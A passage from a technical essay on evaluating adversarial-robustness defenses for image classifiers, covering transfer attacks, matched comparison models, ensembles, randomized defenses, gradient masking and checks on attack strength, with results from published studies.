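| Random image transformations (BaRT-1) | −7.1 | +15.3 | −7.0 |
| More random transformations (BaRT-10) | −44.1 | −4.1 | −45.7 |
| Statistical test for attacks (Odds) | −21.4 | +22.0 | +1.1 |
| Networks that must all agree (BUZz-8) | −17.1 | +47.3 | +7.5 |

The C&W examples hardly transferred, since the undefended network scored only half a point lower on them than on clean pictures. BaRT-10 still scored 45.7 points lower on them than the undefended network. Its transformations lower accuracy on clean pictures by 44.1 points, which accounts for nearly all of that gap.

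Under PGD, BaRT-10 scored 4.1 points lower than the undefended network. Its accuracy fell from 48.7% on clean pictures to 41.4%, while the undefended network's fell from 92.8% to 45.5%. BaRT-10 therefore reduced the drop by 40.0 points but lost 44.1 points of clean accuracy. The smaller drop is weak evidence that the defense works, because a classifier that always predicts the same class loses no accuracy under attack.

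The two largest gains under PGD, those of Odds and BUZz, are not directly comparable with the others. Both defenses can refuse to label a suspicious-looking picture, and Mahmood and colleagues counted a refusal as a failed attack. If they also counted refusals on clean pictures as errors, that would help explain why both defenses lost clean accuracy but gained slightly on the C&W examples.

Differences in clean accuracy can also affect the other parts of the split. If the source model is unusually accurate, or the second seeds are unusually inaccurate, $A$ and $S$ will reflect this as well as the effect of the attack. The evaluator should report each model's clean accuracy next to its score on the saved set. Testing only pictures that all the models label correctly when clean would remove this difference, but it would also change chance level and exclude pictures on which a defense made the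 classifier worse.

### The order of subtraction

The identity measures the effect of retraining first and then the effect of the defense. An evaluator can also measure them in the reverse order if the defense works without changing the network's weights, as filters and JPEG compression do. The evaluator then tests the source model and the second seeds with and without the defense, all on the same saved examples.

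| Weights | Undefended | Defended | Gain from the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2% | 30% | 28 |
| New seed | 35% | 45% | 10 |
| Gain from new weights | 33 | 15 | |

The defense adds 28 points to the source model but only 10 to a network with new weights. Both routes from 2% to 45% add up to 43 points:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{defense first:}\quad & 28+15=43,\\
\text{new weights first:}\quad & 33+10=43.
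\end{aligned}
$$

The separate gains from the defensive filter and from new weights add up to 61 points, 18 more than the two achieve together. This is probably because both disrupt many of the same perturbations, so adding the gains counts some pictures twice.

Averaging the two orders gives 19 points to the defense and 24 to retraining. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among contributors. Each figure includes half of the 8 points between the source model's accuracy and chance level. Counting those points separately gives 8 to chance, 20 to retraining and 15 to the defense.

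The average treats both orders equally and gives a convenient single figure, but no classifier gains 19 points from this defense, so the table is more informative. On this set, the filter adds 28 points if a company keeps the source weights and 10 if it plans to retrain the network anyway.

Even the larger gain may disappear under another attack. Uesato and colleagues found that JPEG compression, with the classifier's weights fixed, raised accuracy on saved adversarial examples by 15 points, but the entire gain disappeared under a stronger attack.

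The design also gives narrower error bars, because the evaluator can test each second seed with and without the defense. A seed that scores high without the defense will often score high with it, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. Suppose the defense adds 7, 12, 9, 13 and 9 points to five second seeds. The average gain is still 10, but the standard deviation of the gains is 2.4, so the 95% margin is 3.0 points instead of 5.8.

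This approach isn't available for adversarial training, which can't keep the source model's weights because it works by changing them. The upper right cell of the table therefore has no meaning.

### Which inputs only the defended model gets right

Two defenses with the same score can succeed on very different images. An evaluator can check this by counting, for each saved example, how many models retrained with a different seed label it correctly.

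The next table extends the invented example to two defended models, P and Q, each with 45% accuracy. It groups the examples by how many of the five second seeds are right. All figures are percentages of the whole saved set.

| Second seeds that are right | Share of examples | P is right | Q is right | Average second seed is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 14 | 3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
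| 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 18 | 14 | 18 | 18.0 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45 | 35.0 |

P correctly labels 14% of the examples that all five second seeds get wrong. Some of this could be due to its new weights, because a sixth undefended network would probably also get a few of these examples right. In the second row, exactly one second seed is right on 10% of the examples, so each of the five is the only one that is right on an average of 2%. A sixth network should, on average, be right where the other five are all wrong on no more than 2% of the examples. About 12 of P's 14 points therefore go beyond what new weights normally recover.

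Q is the only model that is correct on 3% of the examples, barely more than the 2% expected from another seed. Most of its advantage comes from examples that some undefended networks already label correctly. Q seems to make an undefended network's correct labels more consistent, while P corrects mistakes that all the undefended networks share.

P also fails on 4% of the examples that all five second seeds get right, and its average score hides these losses. The defense may have reduced P's accuracy on ordinary pictures, or made it vulnerable to perturbations that don't affect the undefended networks.

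Running all the models on the clean versions of these pictures helps to tell the explanations apart. If P also mislabels the clean versions of the 4%, the perturbations may not be the cause. If the second seeds mislabel the clean versions of the 14% that only P gets right, P has corrected ordinary errors rather than resisted the attack.

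## Choosing the models to compare with

The defense part of recovered accuracy, $D-S$, depends on both the defense and the undefended models used to measure $S$. Those models should differ from the defended model only in the component that the researcher credits with the robustness. If they also differ in architecture, training data or learning rate, the defense part will include the effects of those differences.

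| Defense | Models to compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in front of fixed weights | The same weights without the filter | The whole effect of the filter |
| | The same weights with a meaningless filter of equal strength | What the filter's design adds to disturbing the picture |
| Retrained network | Several second seeds | The change in training |
| Ensemble of networks | An equally large ensemble of undefended networks with different seeds | Whatever the method adds to having several networks |
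| Randomized defense | The same defense with its random draws fixed | The effect of unpredictability |
| Defense with a new architecture | An undefended model of that architecture | Whatever the defense adds to the architecture |

The comparison includes the meaningless filter because almost any disturbance of the picture may spoil some of the saved perturbations. In the invented example, a filter raised the source model's accuracy on the saved set from 2% to 30%. If random noise that changes the pixels by the same average amount raises it to 22%, only 8 of the 28 points come from the filter's design. PixelDefend can change a pixel by twice the attacker's budget, so the noise in a fair comparison might have to be quite strong. Another reasonable way to match strength is to choose the noise level that lowers clean accuracy as much as the filter does.

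If a defended model starts from the source model's weights, the comparison models should too, and they should train for the same number of extra rounds on ordinary pictures. If the architecture is the supposed source of robustness, there is no undefended model with that architecture to compare with, and a saved set of adversarial pictures can't separate robustness from failed transfer. The evaluator then has to attack the old and new architectures directly.

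### When a random classifier helps

If a test set's classes are of equal size, chance level is already known, so there is no need to run a random classifier. A random baseline is more useful when the score measures something other than correct labels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods that try to detect adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, two of them caught 70% of the adversarial pictures only if they also flagged 40% of the ordinary ones. A detector that flags 40% of all pictures at random would catch 40% of the adversarial ones, so these two methods beat chance by 30 points. Their designers hadn't claimed that they worked on CIFAR-10. Similarly, if the evaluator counts every refusal to answer as a failed attack, a model that always refuses scores 100%.

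A constant classifier is also a quick test of the evaluation code. If its accuracy on ten equally sized classes is anything other than 10%, the code has an error.

### Attacking across matched pairs

A matched comparison can include the model the attacker uses to build adversarial examples. One defense Carlini and Wagner tested retrains the classifier with an extra label for such examples. When they built examples on an undefended MNIST network, the defended network flagged 98.5% of them, which made the defense look very effective.

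Carlini and Wagner then split the training data in half and trained one network on each half. The attacker could see the first network and used it to build adversarial examples, which they tested on the second. They did this once with two undefended networks and once with two defended ones. Distortion in the table is the average $\ell_2$ distance between a picture and its adversarial version.

| | Undefended | Defended |
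|---|---|---|
| Success of the attack across the pair | 98% | 98% |
| Distortion across the pair | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Distortion when attacking the network directly | 2.05 | 2.26 |

An attack across the undefended pair already needs a distortion of 5.1, and the defense raises that by only 4%, to 5.3. That 4% could be a difference between training runs, because there was only one pair of each kind. Nearly all the increase from 2.05 to 5.3 comes from attacking a network that the attacker can't see, so comparing those two figures could wrongly suggest that the defense more than doubled the distortion needed.

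Carlini and Wagner also show why the architecture has to match, using a defense that made a weak architecture more robust but not a stronger one. The defense reduces each MNIST digit to a few principal components, the patterns along which the training pictures vary most, and classifies the result with a fully connected network. Fooling the version with 25 components took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one with all 784. But almost any undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool than either. Carlini and Wagner then applied the reduction to a convolutional network, converting the reduced digits back into pictures before classifying them, and found it no more robust than the same kind of network without the reduction.

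### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several networks, usually by averaging or voting. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* also combines its 14 models trained on transformed MNIST digits into an ensemble, and examines whether the protection comes from the transformations or from the number of networks. The transformations in this first experiment were shifts, flips and rotations, which are all reversible. PGD examples built on an ordinary network outside the ensemble reduced the ensemble's accuracy from about 99% to 33%, averaged over five ways of combining the answers.

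One of those five ways uses the answer of a randomly chosen member, which makes it a useful baseline for the others. Whether a majority vote of all 14 members beat this baseline depended on the attack. Under PGD, the vote scored 33.2% and the random member 34.3%. Under a one-step attack, the vote scored 69.4% and the random member 58.7%.

The second experiment used irreversible transformations, such as blurring and compression. An ensemble of 14 networks with these transformations was up to 20 points more accurate under PGD than the 14 with reversible transformations, and enlarging the group to 56 changed little. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* concludes that the limited robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transformations and not from the number of members. The evidence on the number of members is convincing for groups of 14 or more. The role of the transformations is less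 clear, because the main experiments don't include an ensemble of 14 networks trained on ordinary digits with different seeds. Such an ensemble might also have scored 33%, which would mean that the reversible transformations added nothing beyond the effect of new weights.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes this comparison. Its method trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. Given pictures of a cat and a ship, it slightly alters the ship picture until a hidden layer in one member responds much as it does to the cat. It then trains the other members to label the altered picture as a ship, and repeats the process with the picture altered for each member in turn. Yang and colleagues compared these ensembles on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of ordinarily trained networks, matched in size and network type.

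The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. For the third column, the attacker built the adversarial examples on separate undefended ensembles. For the fourth, the attacker trained other ensembles with the defense under test and built the examples on those.

| Ensemble | Clean pictures | Transfer from undefended ensembles | Transfer from ensembles with the same defense | White-box attack |
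|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 3 networks | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Undefended, 8 networks | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 networks | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 networks | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |

Extra undefended networks gave no protection, so neither the number of networks nor their new weights can explain the 51.0% that DVERGE scores with three networks. That is 41 points above the 10% that a constant classifier would score. But most of this gain depends on the attacker using the wrong source model, and a white-box attack removes nearly all of it.

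DVERGE and the undefended ensemble aren't perfectly matched, because DVERGE starts from a fully trained undefended ensemble and trains it further. A stricter comparison would give the undefended networks the same extra training. The extra training probably matters little, since DVERGE did only slightly worse when it started from random weights. GAL, an older method that makes the members' gradients point in different directions, scored 39.8% with three networks in the third column. It used a different optimizer and activation function from the undefended ensemble, so it is harder to tell how much of that score comes from the method.

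An ensemble defense that splits the training data among its networks should also be compared with an undefended ensemble that splits it the same way. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) trained ensembles of seven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 without any defense and tested them with a transfer attack. Accuracy under attack was 0% when every network learned from the full training set and 63% when each learned from its own separate share, although clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

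### Random components

To find out what randomness contributes, Lucas and colleagues reset the random seed before every prediction, so that defenses that normally draw fresh noise used the same noise each time. They then attacked the original and fixed versions of three defenses with PGD. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture, was equally robust in both versions once it used about five copies. Another defense adds noise and then refines the picture with an energy-based model, which scores how plausible a picture is. Its two versions also gave nearly identical results.

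DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean noisy pictures. It scored 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns gave the full 88%. At least 67 of the 88 points therefore don't require randomness. The other 21 require only a little variation between predictions, and they may also reflect a weaker attack. If PGD computes each gradient from only one pattern, the classifier it attacks changes slightly at every step. An attacker who knew all three patterns could average the gradients over them.

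Lucas and colleagues also used an undefended network to check the attack. They searched small slices of the space around each picture, first by trying points on a regular grid and then with PGD. On the undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92% of the pictures that any search could turn into adversarial examples, and the grid found 98%. On a network defended by keeping only the strongest activations in each layer, the grid found 95% but PGD found only 63%, so PGD was missing many of the adversarial examples that still existed.

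A random filter also usually lowers the accuracy of a network that has never seen filtered pictures. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, show how this loss can look like robustness. In their simplest example, each input is a single number. The two classes follow bell curves with variance 1, centered at −1 and +1, and the undefended classifier uses the sign of the number. The defense adds a random amount that averages 1, which shifts both classes upward while the classifier's boundary stays at 0.

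Their formulas give the following results when the random amount has a variance of 1 and the attack budget is 0.5. The survival rate includes only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, original boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, boundary moved to fit | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
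| Same, with a vote over many random draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defense appears to help only in the last column, and only because it causes so many misclassifications before the attack starts. Moving the boundary recovers some of the lost accuracy and reduces the apparent gain. Voting over enough draws cancels the noise and restores the undefended classifier exactly.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations to photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and built the attack on the complete defended system. Fine-tuning the network on transformed pictures raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. So as well as fixing a random filter's draws, the evaluator should test the filter with a network trained on filtered pictures, because a company that wanted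 an accurate classifier would train it that way.

Randomness may not have made the attack much harder. On five earlier randomized defenses, ordinary PGD with enough small steps succeeded at least 96% of the time without averaging its gradients over random draws.

### Tuning the undefended model

Zimmer and Karame presented their study at the AAAI conference in 2026, after releasing a longer version in November 2025. They added no defense and changed only training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The transfer attack used ten source models of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack could submit up to 500 altered versions of each picture to the target and observe its outputs. Both attacks used a budget of 8/255. The table gives results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training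 runs.

| Learning rate | Clean pictures | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack by 48 points but halved it under the query attack. The network at the bottom of the table isn't robust, since 500 queries reduce its accuracy to 13%. It does better under the transfer attack because it has become less like the source models. The longer version of *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) supports this explanation with measurements of the cosine between the gradients of a default network and a target. The median was about 0.25 at high learning rates, close to the 0.3 in the invented linear example, and approached zero as the target's learning rate fell.

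Zimmer and Karame report improvements of up to 64% against transfer attacks and 28% against query attacks. Both figures are in percentage points and come from an ensemble of three networks trained on separate data. The 64-point gain is measured against a learning rate above the default, and the gain over the default is 59 points. The effect was much smaller on ImageNet, where reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

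Zimmer and Karame also define robust accuracy inconsistently. They describe it as accuracy on adversarial examples, but their formula counts a picture as a success whenever the attack leaves the predicted label unchanged, even if that label was wrong. By this formula, a constant classifier would score 100%. If they applied it literally, the share of pictures labeled correctly under attack could be as much as 17 points below the 48%, because the network mislabels 17% of clean pictures. That would still be a large gain from a setting that is not normally considered a defense.

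A search over 100 combinations of settings found a single undefended network with 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. JPEG compression scored 35% and 30%, and adversarial training scored 69% and 68%. The tuned network does better than JPEG compression against transfer, even though JPEG compression seems to add 35 points when compared with the default network's 0%. Adversarial training remains well ahead of the tuned network, especially under the query attack, so a defense can still show a benefit over a tuned undefended model.

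An evaluator should therefore train at least one group of undefended networks with the defended model's settings. If those settings differ from the source model's, these networks aren't second seeds and need a separate line in the results. In the invented example, the second seeds average 35% and the defended model scores 45%. If the networks trained with the defended model's settings average 43%, 8 of the 10 points in the defense part come from the settings. If the developers of the defense also searched for good settings, the undefended model should get a search of the same size, judged by the same criterion and on pictures outside the test set.

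### What to report

To let readers recompute the split and judge the comparison, researchers should report:

- the attack, including its norm, budget, number of steps, loss and random seed, and the number of saved sets;
- the source model's architecture, training data and settings, and whether any other model started from its weights;
- what the comparison models share with the defended model, and how many settings the researchers tried for each;
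- the number of training seeds in each group, with the score of every run, including any that collapsed;
- the clean accuracy of every model, and any pictures left out of the test;
- how the score treats refusals and pictures that the model mislabeled before the attack;
- all four scores, $A$, $C$, $S$ and $D$, on the same saved set, with error bars for $S$ and $D$.

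## What the split can and cannot show

The defense part compares a defended model with second seeds on one saved set. Most readers of a robustness result want to know something else, which is whether an attacker could still fool the model. Obscurity, the gap between accuracy under one attack and worst-case accuracy, connects the two. Let $W$ be the defended model's worst-case accuracy and $O$ its obscurity on the saved set, so that $D=W+O$. Undefended networks have a worst-case accuracy of about zero, so practically all of $S$ is obscurity. The defense part is then

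$$
D-S=W+(O-S).
$$

In the invented example, $D$ is 45% and $S$ is 35%, so the defense part is 10 points whether $W=0$ and $O=45$ or $W=40$ and $O=5$. The four scores can't distinguish the first case, where the defense is useless against a direct attack, from the second, where it is about as good as early adversarial training.

### Small defense parts

Suppose the developers of a defense say that the defense explains why their model labels 45% of the saved examples correctly. Models trained from a second seed without the defense label 35% correctly, so the claim is wrong. This conclusion doesn't depend on the strength of the attack, and it holds for any value of $W$ because the claim concerns only the saved set.

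Whether the split can refute a claim about the defense's share depends on the error bars. With five runs in each group, the defense part was 10 ± 5.8 points, so the defense accounts for at most about 16 of the 43 recovered points, which rules out a claim that it accounts for half. With a single defended model, the margin was 12.2 points. The upper limit would then be 22.2 points, just above half, and the same claim could not be ruled out.

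The ADP ensemble scored 48.5% on transferred PGD examples, 3.0 points more than an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues report one score for each. If single networks vary by 4 points between seeds, the true gain could be as high as 14 points, or it could be a loss. Even if the gain were 14 points, most of the 48.5% would have other causes.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for direct attacks. Defenses often include extra components that aren't meant to provide security, such as one that offsets a side effect of the defense. The evaluator removes the defensive components, keeps the extra ones and attacks the resulting model. If that model still looks robust, the extra components are probably interfering with the attack. If the defense's strength is adjustable, the evaluator can also reduce it and check that the model becomes vulnerable. The same check works on a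 saved set, where $D$ should approach $S$ as the strength approaches zero.

### Large defense parts and hidden gradients

If a defended model scores 80% on the saved perturbations and second-seed models score 10%, those perturbations rarely work on the defended model, but new ones might work every time. The defense may only have changed which perturbations work. One-step adversarial training did this in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

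A white-box test, which attacks the defended model directly, can also mislead. In gradient masking, a model's gradients don't point usefully toward the nearest adversarial examples. Rounding, random noise, or outputs so extreme that the gradient vanishes can cause this. An attacker who follows such gradients fails to find adversarial examples even though they are close by. The white-box test and the saved set then both make the model look more robust than it is, as happened with PixelDefend.

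A more recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Its network receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Extra classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and an operation called CrossMax combines their scores:

1. For each layer, subtract the layer's highest class score, so that its preferred class gets zero.
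2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, keep the third-highest of the layers' scores. The class with the best result wins.

One overconfident layer therefore can't determine the prediction alone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its designers' code and attacked it at a budget of 8/255. The attacks in rows four to six each add to the attack in the row above.

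| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built adversarial examples on that version and ran them on the full defense. A transfer attack that beats a direct one is a sign of gradient masking, and here CrossMax caused the masking. The source model was also closer to the target than an ordinary undefended network or a model trained from a second seed would be, because it differed only in how it combined the scores.

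On CIFAR-10, the final 10.9% is about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. On CIFAR-100, the final 13.6% is well above the chance level of 1%. The test used only 100 pictures, so the standard errors are about 3 points, and only the CIFAR-10 score is compatible with chance. The CIFAR-10 model was not necessarily guessing, because an ordinary undefended network would have scored close to zero under attack, and Zhang and colleagues allow that the defense has a very small amount of robustness. Both scores are still upper bounds on robustness. They are also averages over the defense's random draws, so an attacker who could resubmit a picture would probably do better.

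The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. Its attack had several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program that runs only the original defense and data. Anyone can then measure whether the saved examples stay within the budget.

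The defense had looked promising partly because its gradients made visual sense. When an attack altered a blank image, with no limit on the changes, to get it classified as "cat", the result had cat-like features. Many robust networks have this property, but so do some that aren't robust, including this one and an earlier defense called ME-Net.

### Defenses that passed stronger tests

Testing with an adaptive attack reduces the risk of such mistakes but does not remove it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of every defense substantially, in most cases to the level of a baseline model.

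One of these, "The Odds are Odd", is the statistical test that gained 22.0 points over the undefended network on transferred PGD examples in the study by Mahmood and colleagues. It adds noise to a picture and flags it if the network's outputs change suspiciously. The test flags PGD examples because they tend to be more resistant to noise than ordinary pictures. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until the network gave similar outputs for both. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 17% at a budget of 8/255, and to 0% once they averaged over the noise. The 22-point gain on transferred examples was therefore compatible with no robustness.

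Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the strongest activations in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the picture then switch many activations on or off, which makes individual gradients nearly useless. The attackers estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the picture, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also undergone adversarial training, which gives real robustness on its own, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the network less robust.

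Researchers could also compare defended and undefended networks under direct attack. One defense compresses each picture to its strongest frequency components, to counter attacks that change only a few pixels. Attackers had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool it, compared with the 15 that earlier work reported for an undefended network. This kind of comparison is better evidence about robustness than the defense part, because the attacker built the examples for the defended network.

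### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack is a good standard test, but it can greatly overstate a defense's robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD. Accuracy was 0% when the attacker computed the gradient as if the front end weren't there.

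AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, Square, did reveal the problem in this single model, leaving only 1% accuracy. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and randomly chose one to answer each query. Square left 74% accuracy against this combination, because the random switching between models disrupted its search. The gradient attacks and Square together left 70%, while PGD that bypassed the front ends left 3%.

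The most extreme result came from classifiers first adversarially trained at 2/255. A random ensemble of three, each with a front end, scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, while the best CIFAR-10 model then on the RobustBench leaderboard, which doesn't accept randomized defenses, scored 71.1%. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 18.2% on examples built without the front ends and then transferred. The transfer attack gave the better measurement here, so a low score on saved examples deserves attention even when a model scores well under AutoAttack.

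AutoAttack failed when the front ends hid the gradients and random choices hid the information its gradient-free attack needed. Randomness alone did not make it fail. Boytsov and colleagues also tested random ensembles of three different adversarially trained architectures without front ends. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble trained at 8/255 had 47% accuracy, slightly less than the 52% its members averaged individually under PGD.

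Attacks on random ensembles can also fail when nothing hides the gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studies the usual adaptive version of PGD, which follows the gradient of the members' average loss. It proves that with linear classifiers, this is equivalent to attacking an auxiliary classifier that may not belong to the ensemble.

An invented case shows the effect. Two linear classifiers have weight vectors at right angles, each answers half the time, and an input lies 0.8 from both boundaries. With a budget of 1, an attacker who steps straight toward one boundary fools that classifier and halves the expected accuracy. The average gradient points midway between the two directions. A full step along it covers only 0.71 of the distance toward each boundary, so it fools neither, and the measured accuracy stays at 100%. (Fooling both would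 take a step of 1.13.)

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack considers the members one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. They applied it to random ensembles of two networks that had appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Under the new attack, the ensembles were less robust than the single network. Training methods that push the members' gradients apart can increase the measurement error, because the average gradient then points further from each member's own.

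### When there is no room to improve

A defense may still be useful even if the defense part is small. If the saved examples transfer badly, the second seeds already label most of them correctly, so no defense can add much. Adversarial training can even appear harmful, because it lowers clean accuracy.

Boytsov and colleagues measured 91% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 65% and 42% for an adversarially trained one. Suppose the adversarially trained network scores 60%, a little below its clean accuracy, on any saved set built on an undefended model. The table shows how the defense part would then depend on the second seeds.

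| How well the saved examples transfer | Second seeds | Adversarially trained | Defense part | Difference under direct PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10% | 60% | +50 | +42 |
| Moderately | 35% | 60% | +25 | +42 |
| Badly | 88% | 60% | −28 | +42 |

The defense is the same in every row. Nakkiran's attack, which he designed not to transfer, would produce something like the last row.

The evaluator can detect this problem by subtracting $S$ from the second seeds' clean accuracy. The difference is roughly the most that a defense can improve on $S$, unless it also raises clean accuracy. The difference was only half a percentage point on the C&W examples of Mahmood and colleagues, too little to show which defenses worked. If it is smaller than the error bars, the evaluator needs examples that transfer better. Carlini and colleagues suggest examples that the source model misclassifies with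 high confidence, since these lie further past its decision boundary.

Room for improvement doesn't by itself justify the inference. In the invented example, the second seeds leave plenty of room, yet a defense part of 10 points is compatible with a worst-case accuracy of 40%. A failed defense may also contain a useful idea. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they defeated might improve robustness, although that claim would need a strong adaptive evaluation to support it.

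### Hidden weights as protection

The retraining part, treated so far as an error to subtract, is a real obstacle for an attacker who can't obtain the target's weights. With one training run, a company can produce a second network and keep it secret, and attacks made against the first network can then fail on the second.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) proposed this as a defense in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They trained a pool of networks from different random starting weights. The attacker knows everything about one randomly chosen network, and a second random choice picks the network that classifies the attacked picture. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a pool of ten networks and a targeted ten-step attack. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was about 84%.

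| Budget | Attacked network | Random network from the pool | Majority vote of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.5% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| 0.03 | 43.5% | 71.7% | 84.8% |
| 0.08 | 15.8% | 58.1% | 66.5% |

The pool includes the attacked network, so the third column slightly understates the benefit of new weights. If the two random choices coincide one time in ten, the other nine networks must average about 74.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, which is 31 points more than the attacked network. This difference is the quantity $S-A$ from the split, but here it is credited to a defense. It is small at a budget of 0.01 because the attacked network kept most of its accuracy, so the others had almost no room to improve on it.

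But this attacker was weak. The attack left an undefended network with 43.5% accuracy at 0.03 (close to 8/255), while seven steps of PGD left Mądry and colleagues' undefended networks with 4.1% or less. A targeted attack that misses its target may leave the correct label in place, which could explain part of the difference. The attacker also built each example using only one network.

Other results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the protection can be fragile. Adding a little random noise to one network's weights, with no retraining, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as 69.7 points against a targeted $\ell_2$ attack that stopped as soon as it succeeded. When the attack continued further past the boundary, the noisy network did no better than the original. The retrained networks kept more of their advantage, but it also shrank as the attack grew stronger.

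*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested a similar idea against a more capable attacker in 2025. The defender retrains the model with a different seed and keeps its weights private. The attacker knows how the defender trained it and can train similar models. Attacks built on one model succeeded on another 35% of the time, compared with 90% for direct attacks, so retraining prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker trained more source models and built attacks that fooled them all at once, much as averaging over several sources helped in the linear example.

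Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their defense works only if some of the networks stay secret and have sufficiently different decision boundaries. A secure system can depend on a secret, as encryption depends on secret keys. Carlini and colleagues say that an acceptable secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system.

Network weights satisfy these conditions poorly. Replacing the weights takes another training run. An attacker can learn about them from the model's outputs, as Mahmood and colleagues did when they trained a synthetic network to imitate each defense. An attacker with the wrong encryption key learns practically nothing about a message, whereas 35% of the attacks in the malware study succeeded using a model with the wrong seed.

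The value of the retraining part therefore depends on the attacker. It is zero if the developer publishes the weights, but it may be substantial against someone who has one related model, few chances to query the target and little computing power. A developer who relies on it should measure it against several source models and say which attacker it is meant to stop.

### Checking the attack

Before concluding that a defended model is robust, an evaluator has to show that the attack would have found adversarial examples if they existed. Several quick checks can expose an attack that would have missed them.

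The models needed for the split already allow a useful transfer analysis. The evaluator builds examples on the source model, the second seeds and other copies of the defended model, and runs them on the defended model under test. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using a strong adversarially trained model as a source of examples. They recommend comparing the attacks picture by picture and counting a picture as correctly labeled only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. If transferred examples often work where the white-box attack fails, the evaluator should repair the white-box attack before trusting its result.

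Attacks that don't use the model's gradients provide a similar comparison. Boytsov and colleagues ran PGD with gradients estimated from the model's outputs. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 53% accuracy under this attack and 42% under ordinary PGD, which is the expected order. The ResNet-18 with the front end showed the reverse, with 5% accuracy under estimated gradients and 88% under ordinary PGD. Random search is an even simpler check, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred pictures, starting with large changes and narrowing the search after each success.

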